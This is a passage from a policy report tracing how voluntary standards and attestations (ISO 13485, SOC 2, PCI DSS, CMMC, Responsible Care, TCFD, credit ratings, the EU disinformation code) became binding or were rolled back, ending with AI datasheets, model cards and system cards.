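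A company can also obtain the certificate and carry on much as before. Management researchers call this decoupling, meaning that the daily work does not match the official procedures. Georgiev (2023) examined the informal practices that managers in 21 organisations with ISO 9001 certificates used to get certified without following all the rules as intended. Twenty-one case studies cannot show how common decoupling is, but they do show that it is possible without outright fraud of the kind PIP committed. If customers only ask to see the certificate, managers have little incentive to do more than the auditor will check.

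For this reason, certification is probably more informative when a company adopts the standard to improve its work than when a buyer or a law requires it. A mandate brings in companies that never wanted the quality system it certifies. Results from voluntary adopters, such as those in California, may therefore overstate what a mandate would achieve.

### How the FDA adopted ISO 13485

The FDA adopted the text of ISO 13485 but did not make the certificate a condition of sale. It already had its own quality rule for device manufacturers, and the 1996 revision of that rule had drawn on ISO 9001 and a draft of ISO's supplementary requirements for medical devices. The rule and ISO 13485 overlapped heavily, but a company selling in America and Europe still had to comply with both.

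On February 2, 2024, the FDA issued a replacement, the Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect on February 2, 2026. It incorporates by reference ISO 13485:2016 and the definitions in clause 3 of ISO 9000:2015, according to Jones Day's *FDA's Final Device Manufacturing Rule* (2024). Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said the change would streamline what manufacturers must do to satisfy several regulators, according to RAPS's *FDA issues QMSR final rule with 2-year transition*.

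The FDA's old rule spelled out its requirements section by section, whereas the new one relies on ISO 13485 for most of them and keeps or adds a small set of American provisions, according to NSF's *FDA QMSR* (2026). Foley Hoag's *In Search of Harmonization* (2024) quotes the agency as calling the standard as a whole "substantially similar" to its earlier requirements. Relying on a private standard therefore changed the requirements less than it might seem.

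The additions mostly connect the standard to the rest of American device law. Where ISO 13485 requires a company to identify and trace its devices or report problems to regulators, the rule refers to the FDA's existing requirements. The rule also specifies what a company must record about complaints and repairs, and how it must check labels and packaging before release. If a clause of the standard conflicts with the federal statute on medical devices, the statute prevails.

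A manufacturer does not need an ISO 13485 certificate to comply, and holding one does not exempt it from FDA inspections. The new rule also gives inspectors access to more documents. Under the old rule, the FDA generally did not ask for a company's internal quality audits, its audits of suppliers or its management reviews, but the new rule dropped that exception. Managers who write internal audits must now expect federal inspectors to read them, which could help the FDA find problems but might also make the audits less frank.

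Incorporation by reference ties a rule to one edition of a standard, so the FDA's rule was soon out of date. DNV notes that ISO released a new edition of ISO 9000 in May 2026, three months after the rule took effect, but American manufacturers remain bound by the 2015 definitions.

### Are harmonised standards part of the law?

In Europe, judges had to decide the legal status of a harmonised standard in a dispute over crushed stone. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin using stone from Irish Asphalt. Cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings, the building became unusable, and the builder spent €1.5 million on repairs. Irish judges found that the stone contained pyrite, a sulphur mineral, and did not meet the Irish version of a European standard for aggregates. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret a text that a private body had written.

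In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal. The court noted that the standard determines whether a product gets the presumption of conformity, and that governments may not add requirements for products that meet it. It did not matter that a private body had drafted the text, because the Commission had supervised the work.

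The ruling left the standard voluntary and did not give suppliers a complete defence. The court held that the standard's test methods did not bind an Irish judge in a contract dispute, and that the presumption of conformity did not settle whether goods were fit for sale under Irish law. A product can therefore be legal to sell throughout the EU and still put its supplier in breach of contract.

Lawyers disagreed about how broadly to read the words "part of EU law". The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) takes them to concern only the court's power to interpret standards when national judges ask. On that reading, the ruling would have little effect on how standards bodies write or sell their texts.

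The court went further on March 5, 2024. Two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission in 2018 for copies of four harmonised standards that supported EU laws on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused because the standards bodies claimed copyright, and the EU's lower court upheld the refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The Court of Justice reversed the lower court's ruling. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that people must be able to find out what the law requires, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosure. This reasoning is difficult to reconcile with the narrow reading of *James Elliott*, because the 2024 case did not concern the court's power to interpret a standard.

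The judgment gives people a right to request the standards from the Commission, but it does not require free publication. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, stressed in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) that the court had not questioned their copyright. Sales of standards help pay for the committees that write them, so both bodies have a financial interest in that copyright.

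## How did security attestations become contract terms and legal duties?

European legislators decided what legal effect an ISO certificate had in product law, but in computer security, customers usually made the first demands, and legislators followed later or not at all. A business that hands its data to another firm cannot easily see how well the data is protected, so it asks the firm for a signed statement. In the United States, some of these statements became much more binding than others, and federal officials recently withdrew or suspended two of their own requirements.

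### SOC 2 reports

If a payroll firm miscalculates wages, the error ends up in its customers' accounts, so the customers' auditors need to know whether the firm's controls work. From 1992, accountants reported on such controls under an AICPA standard called SAS 70, according to the Journal of Accountancy. One auditor could examine the payroll firm and write a report for the auditors of all its customers.

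Customers then began asking data centres and online software companies for SAS 70 reports as evidence of good security, although the standard dealt only with financial reporting. The AICPA complained that companies had misused SAS 70 when a suitable attestation standard already existed, according to The Progressive Accountant's *AICPA Updates SAS 70 for the Cloud*. The reports also reached people the standard did not authorise to receive them, as a University of Pennsylvania guide (2020) notes.

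The AICPA replaced SAS 70 for reports issued from June 15, 2011, and introduced three Service Organization Control (SOC) reports. ISACA's *Understanding the New SOC Reports* explains that SOC 1 covers controls over financial reporting, while SOC 2 covers security and related matters such as privacy. SOC 3 is a shorter report that a company can post on its website.

A SOC 2 report can be Type 1 or Type 2. Suppose a software company says it closes the accounts of departing employees within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the company had a suitable procedure in place on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks whether the procedure worked over a period, often six months or a year. The auditor might take a sample of employees who left and compare their last day with the day their accounts closed. A Type 2 report is much better evidence, because a company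 can write a good procedure the week before the auditor arrives.

Even for a Type 2 report, the company chooses which systems to include and designs its own controls to meet the AICPA's criteria. The auditor then gives an opinion and sometimes lists failures. The report is an attestation, not a certification, so the company can properly say only that it had the examination. A customer who asks for the report but doesn't read it won't know which systems it covers or whether the auditor found failures.

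Few laws name SOC 2. Data protection laws more often require "reasonable" or "appropriate" security without specifying how to achieve it. Customers made SOC 2 reports nearly compulsory for many software sellers because the reports save work on both sides. A company with 500 business customers cannot host 500 separate audits, and most of those customers could not afford to conduct one. Once large customers expect a report, a seller without one has to answer long questionnaires or risk losing the sale.

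### The payment card standard

Card companies have more power over a shop than an ordinary customer has over a software seller, because few shops can do without card payments. In 2004, Visa, Mastercard and three other card brands agreed on a common security standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, and in 2006 they set up a council to maintain it. The brands themselves enforce it through the banks that process shops' payments. A shop's contract with its bank requires the shop to comply, and the bank can pass on fines or stop processing payments if it doesn't. The largest shops need an outside assessment every year, while smaller ones can usually fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

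These contracts left out the banks that issue cards. After a breach, an issuing bank had to replace its customers' cards and refund fraudulent purchases, but it usually had no contract with the shop that had lost the data. In 2007, Minnesota's legislators addressed this problem by writing one of the standard's rules into law, a ban on keeping a card's security code or the full contents of its magnetic stripe after a sale, as CU Times' *Minnesota Becomes First State to Require PCI Data* (2007) reported. A business that breaks the ban and then suffers a breach must reimburse the issuing banks for costs that include notifying customers, reissuing cards and refunding unauthorised transactions, according to *A Legal Guide to Privacy and Data Security 2026* (2026).

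Nevada's legislators went further in 2009 and adopted the entire standard. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Security measures for data collector that accepts payment card* (2013), a business that accepts cards "shall comply with the current version" of the standard. Unlike the FDA's rule on ISO 13485, Nevada's wording lets a private council change the legal duties of those businesses by publishing a new edition. The section was still in force in 2025.

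The legislators seem to have misunderstood the system they were borrowing. They told businesses to comply by the date set in the standard or by the council, but the card brands set those dates, as Fox Rothschild's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard Comes to Nevada* (2009) pointed out. The legislators also added a safe harbour, under which a business that complies is not liable for damages after a breach unless its gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused the breach. According to InfoLawGroup's *Nevada Law Incorporates PCI and Provides a Liability Safe Harbor* (2009), this clearly covered claims under the Nevada statute and might cover others.

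A 2010 Washington State law doesn't require companies to follow the card standard, but it gives those that do a defence against liability. Under the law, large merchants and payment processors must reimburse banks for the costs of replacing cards if their failure to take reasonable care led to a breach. They escape this liability if they had encrypted the data, or if an assessment within the previous year had confirmed that they met the standard.

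### Defence suppliers and the 110 requirements

The US Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings. NIST's SP 800-171 lists 110 security requirements for protecting this information, including controlling who can log in, keeping records of activity and fixing known software flaws. The department has required its suppliers to comply with SP 800-171 since 2016, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

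At first the department largely trusted suppliers to meet the security requirements they had agreed to. In 2019 its Inspector General found that they did not consistently do so. Suppliers did not yet have to file scores, so the finding was about broken contract terms more than false scores. The department responded by requiring suppliers to assess themselves by a common method and enter the result in a government database. It also began work on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme for checking suppliers' claims.

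The scoring method dates from the Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020). A supplier starts with 110 points and loses 1, 3 or 5 for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much the gap affects security, as Secureframe's *DoD Assessment Methodology* explains. The possible deductions add up to 313, so the lowest score is −203.

Suppose an engineering firm fully meets 105 of the 110 requirements and has these gaps:

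| Gap | Points lost |
|---|---|
| It does not scan its systems for vulnerabilities | 5 |
| Administrators and remote users need a second proof of identity to log in, such as a code from a phone, but other staff do not | 3 |
| It does not encrypt sensitive information on mobile devices | 3 |
| It has never tested its plan for responding to an attack | 1 |
| It does not label storage devices that hold sensitive information | 1 |
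| **Total** | **13** |

The firm's score is 110 − 13 = 97. It would have lost 5 points for the login gap if it had required no one to give a second proof of identity. The current federal rule, eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, gives partial credit for this requirement and only a few others. Most requirements count as unmet unless they are fully met, so if the firm encrypts nine of its ten laptops, it still loses all 3 points.

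Under CMMC, a firm that scores at least 88 can get a conditional status, which gives it 180 days to close its remaining gaps. But it can postpone only gaps worth 1 point, with a narrow exception for encryption. The firm in the example must therefore fix its scanning, logins and mobile devices before it can get that status, even though its score of 97 is well above the threshold.

### A false score

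MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself a score of 104 in 2021, losing only 6 of a possible 313 points. The next year it hired an outside firm to check, which gave it a score of −142 and found that it failed 78% of the requirements, The Record reported. The lower score meant that it had lost 252 points.

MORSECORP took nearly a year to correct its score. It filed a new score of 57 in June 2023, three months after the Justice Department served it with a subpoena, according to JD Supra. The company's head of security had brought the allegations under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and share in any money recovered.

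In 2025 MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had claimed payment from the Army and Air Force while knowing that it had not met the contracts' security requirements, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The company also admitted to facts behind the case. There was no indication that anyone had stolen protected information. A supplier can therefore owe millions for a false statement about security even if no attacker exploits the gap.

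The case also shows how much enforcement can depend on luck. The department had the false score on file but had no reason to doubt the company based on the number alone. The truth came out because MORSECORP paid for an honest assessment and an insider reported it.

### CMMC and its suspension

CMMC was supposed to make such discoveries routine. It has three levels, according to GAO. At Level 1, companies with only basic contract information check themselves each year against 15 requirements. At Level 2, companies with more sensitive information must meet all 110 requirements, and those with defence-related information need an assessment by an accredited private firm every three years. At Level 3, a government team checks companies with the most critical information against 24 more requirements.

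Suppliers objected to the cost and complexity of the original plan, and the department simplified it in November 2021. It issued the programme rule in October 2024 and, in September 2025, the rule that put CMMC into contracts (Federal Register, 2025). The first phase began on November 10, 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Outside assessments at Level 2 were due to become a general condition of new contracts a year later.

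On July 13, 2026, the department suspended that second phase. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that CMMC imposed "prohibitive compliance costs", especially on small businesses, and that there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of private assessors.

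The shortage was real, though its size is hard to judge. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026) reports that by the end of March there were 103 authorised assessment firms, and 1,074 companies held Level 2 certificates. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, compares the certificates with a defence industry of 200,000 to 300,000 organisations. This comparison overstates the gap, because many of those organisations hold no information that would require a certificate.

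The cost estimates are also hard to interpret. The department cited Small Business Administration estimates of about $593,800 for outside certification and $388,600 for self-assessment. By those estimates, self-assessment costs only about a third less. The department's earlier estimates for an assessment ranged from $4,042 to $117,768. The Small Business Administration's larger figures probably include much of the work of meeting the requirements, which suppliers with sensitive information already had to do under their contracts.

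The 110 requirements remain despite the suspension. According to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, suppliers must still assess themselves and affirm the result every year, and the government will carry out some assessments. However, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) explains that contracting officers had to remove the outside assessments from active solicitations and contracts.

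A task force then asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) quotes Davies as saying that over half supported the suspension. The respondents were mostly companies that would have to pay for the assessments, so their support is better evidence of the burden than of the security benefit. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and has the opposite interest, responded by calling CMMC's market-based approach "the converse of bureaucracy", but it supported cutting unnecessary cost and duplicate paperwork. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force outlined short- and medium-term changes in late October.

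### The secure-software form

The federal government also asked for attestations from the companies that sold it software. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had inserted malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, a software company, and used it to break into several federal agencies' networks. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order on cybersecurity, which led to OMB's September 2022 memo on self-attestation by software producers.

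OMB approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. A senior executive used it to declare, among other things, that the company built its software in a secure environment, tracked where its components came from and checked for vulnerabilities. These practices came from a voluntary NIST framework for secure development. As with the defence scores, the government relied on the company's own statement.

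The requirement began to weaken when the Trump administration dropped a plan to write it into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). OMB withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also argued that it had kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own risks and had failed to address insecure hardware.

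"Unproven" was fair, since agencies had used the form for less than two years, but Vought cited no evidence that it had failed. The complaint about burden is harder to assess. Writing for the industry group SAFECode, Lipner reported in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group had not found the attestation especially burdensome. Lipner's main concern was that the form covered only some of NIST's recommended practices. Lipner thought a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements anyway. That is plausible for large software companies, but it doesn't show how heavy the burden would be for a small company that had to build such a programme first.

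Agencies may still use the form and may require a list of a program's components in their contracts. A software company may therefore face different demands from different agencies, which the single form was meant to prevent.

### Buyers, evidence and politics

SOC 2 and the card standard spread mostly because buyers had the power to demand them. Their spread didn't require an official finding that companies had lied about their security, and it didn't depend on who was in government. The three states passed their laws after the card brands had made the standard a condition of business, and those laws mainly changed who paid after a breach.

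Evidence had more influence in defence. The department moved towards outside assessment because the Inspector General found that suppliers were not meeting the requirements, but the programme still fell behind schedule once its cost became a political problem. When the department suspended the second phase, it did not claim that self-assessments had become more reliable. A month earlier, another supplier, LOGZONE, had agreed to pay $507,144 over similar allegations after government assessors gave it a score of −170.

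A change of government explains the end of the software form much better than it explains the partial suspension of CMMC. The first Trump administration created CMMC, the Biden administration revised it, and the second Trump administration put it into contracts, then suspended part of it eight months later. The approaching deadline and the shortage of assessors are more likely causes of the suspension. The second Trump administration does appear to prefer self-attestation, however. In June 2026, federal officials proposed extending NIST's requirements to nearly all federal contractors that handle sensitive information, with no outside assessment.

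Large defence contractors can still demand more from their suppliers than the department does. Before the suspension, L3Harris's missile business asked suppliers that needed a certificate to prove by July 30 that they had one. Three days after the suspension, Elbit Systems of America told its suppliers to check with their Elbit buyer before cancelling an outside assessment, because existing requirements might still apply.

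## Why do some practices become binding while others stall or are rolled back?

Companies sometimes write their own rules to make a law less likely. If an industry already provides some of the benefits a law would bring, fewer people will think the law worth campaigning for. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) turned this idea into an economic model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*.

### Volunteering to head off a law

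In the model, firms first choose how much to restrain themselves. Citizens then decide whether to organise politically, which is costly. If they do, they and the firms lobby over how strict the law will be. The firms therefore want to restrain themselves just enough that citizens don't find organising worth the cost.

Suppose a law would bring 10 units of protection, each worth 5 to citizens, and campaigning for it would cost them 20. If firms do nothing, citizens will campaign, because they gain 50 − 20 = 30. If firms volunteer 6 units, a law would add only 4 more, worth 20. That only equals the cost of campaigning, so citizens would gain nothing from it. If firms volunteered 5 units, a law would add 5 more, worth 25, and citizens would still campaign.

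In the example, this leaves citizens no worse off. The 6 voluntary units are worth 30 to them, the same as they would have gained from the law after paying for the campaign. The firms avoid providing the other 4 units that the law would have required.

Suppose a scandal doubles the value of each unit to 10. The 4 missing units are now worth 40, twice the cost of campaigning, so the law passes, with the firms' own text available as a draft. The firms could still prevent it by volunteering 8 units in total, but they would have to act quickly, and their promise would be hard to believe during a scandal.

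A voluntary text can also help the campaigners by giving them a draft to copy. If that cuts the cost of the campaign from 20 to 15, the missing 4 units are worth campaigning for even without a scandal. An industry that documents its practices well may therefore lead to the law it hoped to avoid.

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that firms cut their releases when the threat grew. This is decent evidence that firms respond to political pressure, but weaker evidence that the cuts prevented any laws, because researchers can't observe which laws would have been proposed without them.

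Innes and Sam (2008) list other reasons firms volunteer, including avoiding liability, boycotts and inspections. A firm may also want to encourage stricter standards because they would raise its competitors' costs. Two companies could therefore sign the same code, one hoping it leads to stricter standards and the other hoping it prevents them. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may offer firms a voluntary programme because political opposition has ruled out a tax. Such a programme may be a weak substitute for legislation and never lead to any.

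### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public came to distrust the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% by 1990. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found them only in industries that the public and government considered untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

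The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code contained more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution prevention and emergency preparation, but set no performance levels. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose how much and which kind, so in principle using less office paper could count. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

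King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility's total with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than the rest.

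Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test relied only on companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier. The study therefore cannot establish that Responsible Care did harm, but the researchers found no sign that the code made members improve faster. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the code look like a success.

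King and Lenox blame the absence of penalties. The association had not expelled any member for failing to follow the code, and it did not require outside checks. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox contrast this approach with the nuclear power industry's self-regulation, which was backed by a federal regulator that could order a plant to shut down. Nuclear operators were also fewer and competed less, so the regulator may not explain the whole difference.

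Congress never made Responsible Care compulsory, but it did legislate on one part of the same subject, chemical accidents. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act led to rules that require companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophic accident could happen and adopt a plan to prevent one. Coglianese and Nash (2006) note that the industry's programme has much in common with this law. The similarity doesn't prove that Congress copied the programme, because the industry association was writing its code at around the same time as Congress was debating the amendments. If the industry hoped the programme would prevent a law on chemical accidents, it didn't achieve that aim.

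### Climate disclosure: a duty and a retreat

Climate reporting became compulsory much faster. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, set up the industry-led Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). Two years later the task force published 11 recommendations on what companies should tell investors about climate risk, covering governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets.

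Companies were slow to follow the task force's recommendations voluntarily. The task force reported in 2021 that, on average, only one company in three made disclosures that matched them, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). British officials acted before the practice became customary. From January 2021, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) required some listed companies to "comply or explain", which let a company depart from the recommendations if it gave its reasons. From April 2022, more than 1,300 of the largest British companies and financial institutions had to make climate disclosures by law, according to the UK government's *UK to enshrine mandatory climate disclosures for largest companies in law*.

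In January 2026 the FCA proposed to go further and make listed companies follow a new British climate standard, without the option of explaining why they had not. It dropped that plan on September 30, after companies raised concerns about cost and competitiveness (Seers, 2026, *UK regulator abandons mandatory climate disclosures for listed companies*). Under the final rules in the FCA's *PS26/19* (2026), companies must report against the new standards from 2027 or explain why they do not. The decision does not affect the separate legal duty from 2022.

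The FCA found that 92% of the 350 largest listed companies complied with the TCFD's recommendations in their 2025 reports. This suggests that a comply-or-explain rule can get most large companies to comply, which weakens the case for a mandate. But it also makes the complaint about cost less persuasive, unless most of the cost comes from what the new standard adds.

The EU's duty was much broader. A 2022 directive required large companies to report on social and environmental matters as well as climate, under detailed European standards. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt four in five of the companies covered, leaving about 10,000 (Hodgson, 2025, *Commission delivers first phase of 'simplification' drive*). Legislators then exempted even more companies (ESG Today, *EU States Give Final Approval to Omnibus Package to Cut Sustainability Reporting*). *Directive (EU)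 2026/470* (European Union, 2026) requires reporting only from companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million.

The legislators gave burden and competitiveness as their reasons. They also dropped a plan for auditors to eventually examine the reports more rigorously. In July 2026 the European Commission cut mandatory data points by more than 60% and expected each company's reporting costs to fall by over 30%, according to its *Commission adopts revised sustainability reporting standards to reduce administrative burdens* (2026).

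The Commission adopted a voluntary standard for smaller companies. Under the directive, a large company gathering information for its own report may not require a supplier with 1,000 employees or fewer to provide more than the standard covers, and the supplier has a legal right to refuse. The limit does not apply to information that the large company wants for other purposes, such as managing its own risks, so a determined buyer can probably still get the extra information. American defence suppliers have no comparable protection when a large contractor demands a certificate that the government no longer requires.

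### Credit ratings: written in, then ordered out

A credit rating is a private firm's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. John Moody began publishing ratings of railway bonds in 1909 as a service to investors. After heavy bond losses in the Depression, American bank supervisors began to rely on ratings. In 1931 they gave highly rated bonds better treatment in banks' accounts, and in 1936 they barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the SEC used ratings to help set how much capital brokers had to hold.

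Under these rules, a rating agency could change the legal treatment of a single bond by changing its grade, which gave it more precise control than Nevada's law gave the payment card council. The rules also guaranteed demand for ratings, even inaccurate ones, and by the 1970s the agencies were earning most of their fees from the issuers whose bonds they rated.

The credit rating agencies gave top grades to thousands of mortgage securities that failed in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The federal commission that investigated the crisis reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. In 2010 Congress ordered federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and write their own tests of creditworthiness.

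Removing credit ratings from federal rules took a long time because officials had to find something to replace them. The SEC removed them from one of its trading rules only in 2023. Congress could remove ratings from federal rules much more easily than from the market, where many investment funds and loan contracts still refer to them, so a company that wants to borrow can rarely do without one.

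### The disinformation code: optional, with consequences

Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the first companies to sign the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018, amid alarm over foreign interference in elections. The signatories promised, among other things, to label political advertising and act against fake accounts. In 2020 the Commission found that they applied the code unevenly and that outsiders could not properly check their reports. A longer version followed in 2022, with 34 signatories.

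By then the EU was adopting the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, including to elections. Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023. In February 2025 the Commission and national regulators recognised the code under the Act, effective July 1. A large platform that signs the code must now have independent auditors check every year whether it keeps its commitments.

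Signing the code remains voluntary and does not prove that a platform complies with the Act. But the Act's preamble says that regulators may consider an unexplained refusal to participate when deciding whether a platform broke the law. X therefore avoided the code's specific commitments but still had to meet the Act's underlying duties. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking other parts of the Act, including the rules on advertising transparency.

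Platforms can also stay in the code but commit to less. Shortly before the Commission recognised the code, Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos. Companies that choose their own commitments have a reason to make fewer when those commitments become easier to enforce.

### Comparing the cases

The table lists these four cases alongside others from auditing, product certification and computer security. A practice counts as "binding" here once a law or government contract attaches consequences to it. Two of the security texts came from NIST, a government agency, not industry.

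| First practice | Trigger | Years until binding | Who verifies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants' audit guidance, 1917 | Crash of 1929; later the McKesson and Enron frauds | 16 for audits themselves; 24 for the profession's standards | Federal board's inspectors | Binding; the board now controls the text |
| ISO 9001, 1987 | EU reform of product law | 3, as one route to market | Notified bodies | Still in use; stricter checks after the PIP scandal |
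| Payment card standard, 2004 | Banks' costs after breaches | 3 in Minnesota (one rule); 5 in Nevada (all of it) | Outside assessors or the shop itself | Law in a few states, contract terms elsewhere |
| SOC 2 reports, 2011 | Customers' demands | No general legal duty | Accountants | Nearly compulsory for many software sellers |
| NIST requirements for defence suppliers, 2015 | Need to protect defence information | About 1 | Mostly the suppliers | Still binding; expansion of outside checks suspended |
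| NIST secure software framework, 2020 | SolarWinds hack | About 2 | The sellers | Attestation requirement withdrawn |
| Responsible Care, 1989 | Bhopal disaster | Never | At first, the companies | Private code; a separate law on accident planning |
| TCFD recommendations, 2017 | Concern about investors' exposure to climate risk | About 5 | Auditors, for EU reports | UK duty kept; EU duty cut back |
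| Credit ratings, 1909 | Bond losses in the Depression | 22 | No federal supervisor until 2007 | Removed from many federal rules |
| EU disinformation code, 2018 | Alarm over election interference | 7, for signatories only | Independent auditors | Recognised in law; X has left |

Many of the binding rules followed a public failure, as the theory predicts, but a failure was not always necessary. EU legislators accepted quality systems without a scandal. A failure was also not enough to make a particular code binding, since Responsible Care remained private after Bhopal. The response also depended on what people blamed for the failure. After the McKesson and PIP frauds, critics blamed too little checking, and the checks became stricter. After the 2008 financial crisis, they blamed the credit ratings themselves, and Congress ordered agencies to remove them from their rules.

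A mandate is easier to defend when the practice is already widely used, since legislators can point out that respectable firms comply. Audits, the card standard and credit ratings all had this advantage, but the TCFD's recommendations became law in Britain without it.

In all ten cases, officials could borrow an existing text or set of ratings, but that is partly because of how the cases were chosen. A comparison of voluntary practices leaves out laws that officials wrote from scratch, so it can't show how much a ready text improves the chances of legislation, though busy legislators have an obvious reason to want one.

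Having an enforcer is probably the most important condition for changing what companies do. Card brands could cut off payments and the PCAOB could bar an auditor, whereas the chemical association expelled nobody. But having an enforcer did not protect CMMC from political reversal.

The recent reversals also tended to come before the duties took effect. Officials suspended the second phase of CMMC before it began, eased the PCAOB's new quality control standard before it applied, and dropped the FCA's mandate before adopting it. Most of the companies that the EU released from sustainability reporting had not yet had to publish a report. A duty may be easiest to remove when companies know it will cost them but have not yet spent the money, and few people rely on the results. The rule's legal form seems to have mattered less, since the EU cut back its directive a little over three years after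 adopting it and OMB withdrew its memo on software attestation after about the same time.

Ten hand-picked cases can't establish how often voluntary practices become binding, stall or are rolled back. Well-known practices are easier to find than codes that companies quietly abandoned, so the table probably overstates how often practices become binding. It is also much easier to identify the trigger for a law that passed than to count the scandals that led to nothing. The cases are more useful for ruling out general rules, since one exception is enough. Responsible Care, for example, shows that a disaster, a detailed text and wide membership do not together guarantee that a code becomes law.

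## What did AI developers document before any law required it?

AI developers published documents about their products several years before legislators asked for any. The earliest came from researchers worried about biased software, and later ones from companies worried that their models could help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks. Like the chemical companies in Responsible Care, the developers chose what to write and mostly assessed themselves.

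### Datasheets and model cards

An electronic component comes with a datasheet that lists its test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for the datasets that developers use to train and test AI. The proposal was a response to products that worked badly for some groups of people. For example, three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about up to 33% of darker-skinned women.

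A datasheet answers questions about why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what it is suitable for, and how they distribute and maintain it. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also didn't want software to fill in the answers, because they hoped writing a datasheet would make people think harder about the data. They warned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. No auditor checks it, so it is closer to a defence supplier's self-assessment than to a SOC 2 report.

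*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to trained models. It proposed a one- to two-page record with nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, test results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The card was meant to stop people from using a model for unsuitable tasks. For instance, a developer could warn that a model does not work on very short texts.

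The most demanding part of a model card was the test results, which developers were supposed to break down by group and by combinations of groups. The card for a program that detects smiles might give separate error rates for women, older people and older women. But Mitchell and colleagues did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accepted that companies might be unable to provide details of their training data. These allowances probably made the format easier for companies to adopt, but they also let companies leave out much of what a regulator might want to know.

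Model cards spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them and listed tools for writing them, including one from the US Census Bureau. It found that cards had a moderate effect on model downloads, so developers had some practical reason to write them.

### From explaining products to reporting on safety

A model card describes one model, but a product such as a news feed may combine several. In February 2022 Meta's researchers proposed a system card to cover the whole product. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) described a card that would give an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how they use people's data. Meta's announcement, *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), presented the card as a way to help ordinary users understand how AI shapes what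 they see.

Within two years, OpenAI was using the name "system card" for a safety report on a new release instead of a guide for users. Its 2022 system card for DALL·E 2, an image generator, summarised early findings about the risks and what the company was doing about them, according to an extract in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023) covered testing by outside experts, evaluations of the main risks, and safeguards.

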